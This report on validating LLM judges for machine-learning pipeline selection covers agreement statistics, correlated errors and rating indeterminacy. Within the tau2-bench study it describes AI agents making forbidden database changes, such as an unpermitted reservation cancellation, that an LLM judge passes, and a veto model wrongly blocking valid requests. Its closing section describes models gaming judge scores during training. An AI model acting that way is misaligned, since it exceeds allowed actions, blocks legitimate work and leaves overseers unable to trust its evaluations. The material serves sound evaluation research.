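The tasks also became easier in some ways, so the 30-point rise does not measure progress. Requiring the same answer when the two options are swapped lowers the first figure, and dropping near-ties raises the third. Always predicting a lower score would have been right for a little over half of the changes in the last study. If predicted and actual gains followed bell curves, that study's R² of 0.49 would correspond to choosing the better of two changes about 75% of the time, which is fairer to compare with the other figures.

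Testing old and new models on the same experiments shows the trend more clearly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same series. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.608, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211 because identical runs give different results. The models' error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and they have closed about half of the gap between those two values.

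Their ability to plan experiments has improved much faster. The same researchers estimate that the computing time the best models need to match an expert has halved about every three months since December 2025. A model that is good at finding a strong pipeline through repeated experiments may therefore be worse at recognising one by reading it.

### What a held-out score misses

When two pipelines are nearly equal, the better one may score lower on held-out data by chance, so a judge that always picked the better pipeline would sometimes be marked wrong. Suppose two churn pipelines give different predictions for 10% of the 1,409 test customers, and one is truly more accurate by one percentage point. The measured difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the better pipeline would score higher only about 88% of the time. Random variation in training makes the result even less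 certain.

Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so they do not know how well a perfect forecaster could have done. Their models predicted the direction correctly more often when the researchers excluded changes smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is expected if the sign of a small change is partly chance. Excluding them makes the correct answers more reliable but also removes the close calls from the test.

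Validation scores also sometimes favor the wrong pipeline. Zheng and colleagues found that the pipeline with the better validation score had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. Their best judge, which read the code without running it, was right in 61.5% of pairs, so its improvement over guessing was about half as large.

An organiser can reduce the noise by running the leading pipelines several times with different random seeds and data splits. If the gap between the best two is no larger than the variation between runs, the organiser can accept either as a correct choice. The organiser can also report how far the judge's choices fell short of the best pipeline's performance, as well as how often the judge picked the winner, so that a near-tie does not count as a serious mistake.

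Repeating a test does not correct for differences between the test and real use. Suppose a pipeline that predicts customer churn relies on a column staff fill in only after a customer leaves. It would score well on held-out customers in every run but fail on current ones. An expert who knew about the column would reject the pipeline, and that choice would be counted as wrong if it were judged by measured performance.

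## What agreement says about the quality of the judgement

A judge can agree with an expert because both found the best pipeline or because both made the same mistake, and an agreement figure does not distinguish the two cases. How well it measures the judge's skill depends on how often the experts are right and whether the judge shares their mistakes.

### From accuracy to agreement

Suppose each task has one best candidate among K. An expert finds it with probability *a* and the judge with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the other K − 1 candidates. Both are then right on a share *ab* of the tasks and both wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). When both are wrong, they pick the same candidate with probability 1/(K − 1), so

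agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(K − 1).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same formula in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to estimate how often two unrelated language models would agree on multiple-choice questions. They treat any agreement above that level as a sign that the models make similar mistakes.

| Expert is right | Judge is right | Agreement with two candidates | Agreement with five candidates |
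|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 51% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 70% |

With two candidates, an expert who is right half the time agrees with any judge 50% of the time, however accurate the judge is. The researchers who predicted experimental results for Wen and colleagues were right about half the time, so agreement with them would reveal almost nothing about a judge's accuracy. If an expert is right on 70% of tasks, even a perfect judge agrees with the expert on only 70% of them, and the expert is wrong whenever the two disagree.

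The same agreement figure can also fit very different judges. Agreement of 58% on pairs could come from a judge that is right 90% of the time and experts who are right 60% of the time, or the other way round. Agreement between experts can help narrow the possibilities if mistakes are independent. In the invented study with 12 tasks and five candidates, two experts agreed 50% of the time, which would make each of them right about 69% of the time. The judge agreed with them 56% of the time, so it would be right about 78% of the time.

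When a model and an expert often agree on a difficult task, it is hard to believe that their mistakes are independent. DeepSeek-V3.2 found the best of five pipelines 31% of the time. If an expert did equally well and their mistakes were independent, the two would agree on about 22% of tasks. Agreement of 40% on such a shortlist would have to come mostly from something other than finding the best pipeline, such as similar tastes or mistakes.

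### When both make the same mistake

The judge and the expert can agree on 90% of tasks even if each is right on only half of them. With 100 tasks and two candidates per task, this would happen if both picked the better candidate on 45 tasks, both picked the worse one on another 45, and they disagreed on the last ten, with each right on five.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation. If two raters have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of tasks on which both are wrong is

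*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The correlation adds the same amount to the share on which both are right. In the example of 100 tasks, ρ is 0.8. Even a moderate correlation raises agreement substantially. Two raters who are each right on 70% of pairs agree on 58% of them if ρ is 0 and on about 75% if ρ is 0.4.

Candidate B, with its inflated validation score, could produce this kind of agreement. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks include such a candidate among the five, and both the judge and the expert always choose it. On the other 80 tasks, each is right 70% of the time, independently. The leaks then raise their agreement from 51% to 61% but lower the accuracy of each from 70% to 56%.

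An organiser who can run the candidates can check for shared mistakes. When the judge and the expert both miss the best of five pipelines, they would pick the same wrong one 25% of the time if their mistakes were independent and evenly spread. A much higher rate suggests a common cause, though both would also tend to choose a close second-best candidate. The two rounds of choices suggested earlier, first without validation scores and then with them, are a stronger test.

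### Evidence of shared mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed substantially on questions they both got wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

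Adding more judges therefore helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones, by the same formula as the design effect for experts who share a task. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent votes would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

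Statistical corrections recover some of the loss, though no weighting can help when every judge picks the same wrong pipeline. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* describes a method that learns which judges tend to vote together and gives less weight to redundant votes. With ten judges deciding whether a retrieved passage was relevant, its accuracy was 0.912, compared with 0.820 for weighting the judges by reliability alone. The older methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

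Choosing judges from different companies is also only a partial solution. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models assess true and false claims. After they removed the models' bias towards answering yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also trained simple classifiers to tell true claims from false ones using each model's internal activations instead of its written answers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

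An organiser can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked separately about two claims, exactly one of which had to be true, so a model that accepted both was wrong about one. For candidate B, the organiser could ask in one call whether the oversampling comes before the split, and in another whether it comes after. This method misses models that are consistent but wrong, so it gives only a minimum number of mistakes.

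Models of different kinds may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. "Wrong" means different from the human labels, so mistakes in the labels may account for part of the overlap.

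There is less evidence on mistakes shared between models and people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one problem, a bowl of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often got it wrong. Across problem types, the scores of gemma-4-12b, the model that best matched people, correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. People also tended to repeat their errors when they saw a problem again, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

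The models that matched people best were not the most accurate. People were right 71% of the time and gemma-4-12b 61%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 reached 90% and 87%, but their answers matched people's less closely. The participants were not experts and the problems had nothing to do with data, but choosing a judge by its resemblance to people would have meant choosing a worse one in this case.

LLM judges and people may also share biases about sources. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites a study in which both were susceptible to authority bias but responded differently to misinformation. A fashionable model name in a pipeline could similarly bias both an LLM judge and an expert panel. Nobody appears to have measured how often LLM judges and machine learning experts choose the same wrong pipeline.

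### When several candidates are equally good

The accuracy formula assumes that one candidate is best. If candidates A and D are equally good and both raters always pick one of them at random, they agree only half the time even though neither makes a mistake. With three equally good candidates, they would agree a third of the time. If both preferred simple models, they would agree every time without being any more accurate.

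Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task *indeterminate* when more than one answer can be correct. They separate three causes of variation in ratings: real differences in how raters read the task, lapses of attention, and the need to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. *Forced choice*, which requires raters to give a single answer, mixes these causes. The alternative is a *response set*, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

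When experts must pick a single pipeline, measuring agreement with them can favour the worse judge. Suppose A and D are both acceptable on a set of tasks, and experts choose D 70% of the time and A 30%. A judge that always picks A agrees with an expert 30% of the time and never makes an unacceptable choice. Another judge picks D on 60% of the tasks and the leaking candidate B on the other 40%. It agrees with an expert 42% of the time, so it looks better even though it would put faulty pipelines into use.

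The final version of the same paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. The loss should be small when the experts usually see one clear winner.

In a pipeline study, the experts can name their favourite and mark every candidate they would deploy. The organiser then reports how often the judge's first choice is the favourite and how often it is acceptable. Chance agreement is higher for the second figure. If the experts accept two of five candidates, a random pick is acceptable 40% of the time, and if they accept all five, every pick is acceptable.

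### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Repeating an evaluation measures how stable a judge's verdicts are, but not how good they are. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same scores in 97.3% of repeated evaluations and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%. Yet LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a lower correlation with human ratings and a larger average error.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a much wider gap using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated customer requests and can change airline bookings and shop orders in a database. Im collected 2,160 conversations and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each one twice from the transcript. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final state of the database and the agent's actions with the correct ones.

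The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the benchmark failed. The benchmark failed 1,007 conversations, and the judge passed 92.3% of them. In one, an agent cancelled a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, but the judge passed the conversation because it was polite and ended smoothly.

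The benchmark's scoring is also imperfect, so 56.2% is not the judge's accuracy. Im and a colleague from the same organisation labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160, Im estimated that the benchmark's scoring matched the human verdict on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 81.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the judge. These labels are less independent than those of an outside panel.

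In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed all 11, even with the policy document in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, passed six of them without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people considered entirely correct. A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened also caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55.

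The rule had an advantage because someone had already recorded whether each task called for a change. A program can often check similar facts about pipelines, such as whether any learned step runs before the split. A short script would find the leak in candidate B's code even if a judge praised that code on every run.

### Arguments for and against expert agreement

Agreement is fair evidence of good judgement when expert preference is the goal. If a company wants pipelines that its own data scientists will understand and maintain, their choices are the standard, and a judge that predicts them works well. Agreement is also useful when nobody can measure the outcome or when it would take years to appear.

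*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports one of the stronger results of this kind. On whether a proposed law was valid, its judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the combined verdict of five experts, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. Using a combined verdict makes the judge's agreement look higher, but its kappas with individual experts were also high, at 0.66 to 0.88 across the study. Experts who agree this closely are probably applying the same standard, but they could all be making the same mistake.

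A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. If two experts choosing between pairs are each independently right 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of tasks, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 70%. The judge's agreement is limited by how often the experts are right. Some researchers instead treat people's agreement with each other as the upper limit when people disagree. Morabito and colleagues make this argument about creative tasks such as inventing acronyms, where their judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.156 with the average of three blinded raters.

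That limit is the critics' main objection. A perfect judge can get no more than 70% agreement with these experts, while one that copies all their mistakes gets 100%, so an organiser who picks the judge with the highest agreement would pick the imitator. Shared preferences, such as for long explanations or familiar methods, also raise agreement without making the judge more accurate. In *DSArena*, users often passed over the report that all the judges rated more correct, so a judge could have raised its agreement by giving less weight to correctness.

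*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) adds that overall agreement does not establish an evaluator's quality on its own. Two judges with the same overall agreement can differ in how severe they are, which criteria they respond to and how stable they are across settings. For example, one might miss subtle leaks while the other rejects sound but unusual pipelines.

The critics have the stronger case on predictive performance, because a company can measure it by running at least some of the candidate pipelines. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for that measurement if experts predict results as badly as the early studies suggest. No such measurement exists for maintainability or usefulness to a marketing team, so a well-run comparison with experts may be the best evidence available.

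### What a good agreement result supports

If a judge agrees with a blinded panel about as often as a held-out expert does, on enough tasks and with realistic candidates, the organiser can make some claims about the judge but not others.

| Claim | Does the result support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can decide what experts should look at first | Yes, for most purposes | How often the experts' choice survives the judge's cut |
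| The judge can stand in for one expert on similar tasks | Yes | Occasional new comparisons, especially after a model update |
| The judge can make the final selection | Not alone | Measured performance and checks for faults such as leakage |
| The judge will work in a new domain | No | A new comparison on tasks from that domain |
| The judge's score can serve as a training target | No | Results from running the pipelines that the trained model writes |

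**Triage** is the easiest use to justify because people still make the decision. Disagreement between judges can help find the cases that need a person. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a study of AI answers to riddles, two people marking answers right or wrong disagreed on 27% of the items where two LLM judges disagreed, but on only about 3% where the judges agreed. However, the judges shared about two thirds of their errors, so experts who reviewed only the disputed cases would miss many mistakes. They should also review a random sample of the undisputed cases.

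Triage may be more useful for saving money than for improving accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev made the easy decisions and passed uncertain ones to a more expensive LLM judge. Even with the best possible cut-off, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest single judge, because the LLM judges mostly made mistakes on the same decisions as Jev.

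**Standing in for an expert** means giving the verdict that a similar expert would probably have given, including that expert's mistakes. The claim that a model can do this is reasonable for the kinds of data and candidates in the study, but it does not extend to new domains. In the study of local judges, LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.592 with human ratings on factual questions but only 0.026 on mathematics. Similarly, a judge that matches experts on customer tables may do no better than guessing on medical images.

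**Final selection** needs more evidence because nobody corrects the judge's mistakes. How much harm they do depends partly on what the judge may overrule. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested this with a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-7B, that had to choose among several AI answers to the same question. For questions with supporting documents, they compared three ways of choosing:

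- take the most common answer;
- take the judge's favourite;
- keep the most common answer unless it is missing from the documents and the judge's favourite appears there word for word. If neither appears, use a newly written answer that does.

On 300 questions, these methods gave exactly the right answer 15.3%, 15.7% and 17.3% of the time. On a separate set of 30 questions, which Zhang and colleagues used only after fixing the rules, they scored 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%. The judge with full control did worse than a simple vote on that set, while the restricted rule changed the most common answer on eight questions without replacing a correct one. But these percentages represent six, three and eight correct answers, and none of the differences from the restricted rule is statistically significant by the exact test.

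Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the limits on the judge, but the restricted rule could also add new answers, and four of its eight changes used one. On a set of 500 arithmetic problems, the rule scored 58.2% without using the judge's preference, while the judge scored 56.8%. The study therefore supports checking answers against evidence more clearly than it supports restricting a judge.

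The principle is still sensible for pipelines. The company could start with the candidate with the best validation score and let the judge overrule that choice only by naming a fault that a person or a script can confirm. For example, the judge could reject candidate B by pointing to the line that oversamples before the split, but not by calling its design inelegant.

A judge with a veto can also do harm by rejecting valid work. Im tested a model that checked each database change before the agent made it. In two failures Im traced, the model blocked or discouraged valid requests because the summary it received left out the order status or the customer's identity check. A judge that reads shortened code could likewise reject a sound pipeline because the split was in the part that was cut.

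Measured performance is hard to replace with more judging. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the need for correct-answer data by more than half. An organiser who would need to run 100 tasks to compare two pipeline-writing agents without a judge would still need to run at least 50 with such a judge.

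Using the judge as a training target is the most demanding of these uses. A model rewarded for high scores will learn to write pipelines that get them, including kinds that the judge overrates. Such pipelines may have been rare or absent when the experts made their choices, so the original agreement figure does not cover them.

There is little evidence on training. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward that combined seven scores, including logic and factual support, and found that on new questions it did no better than ordinary training. They used only one random seed, so they could have missed a small benefit. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes. If the judge and the pipeline writer both overlook leakage, training the writer on the judge's scores does not discourage it.
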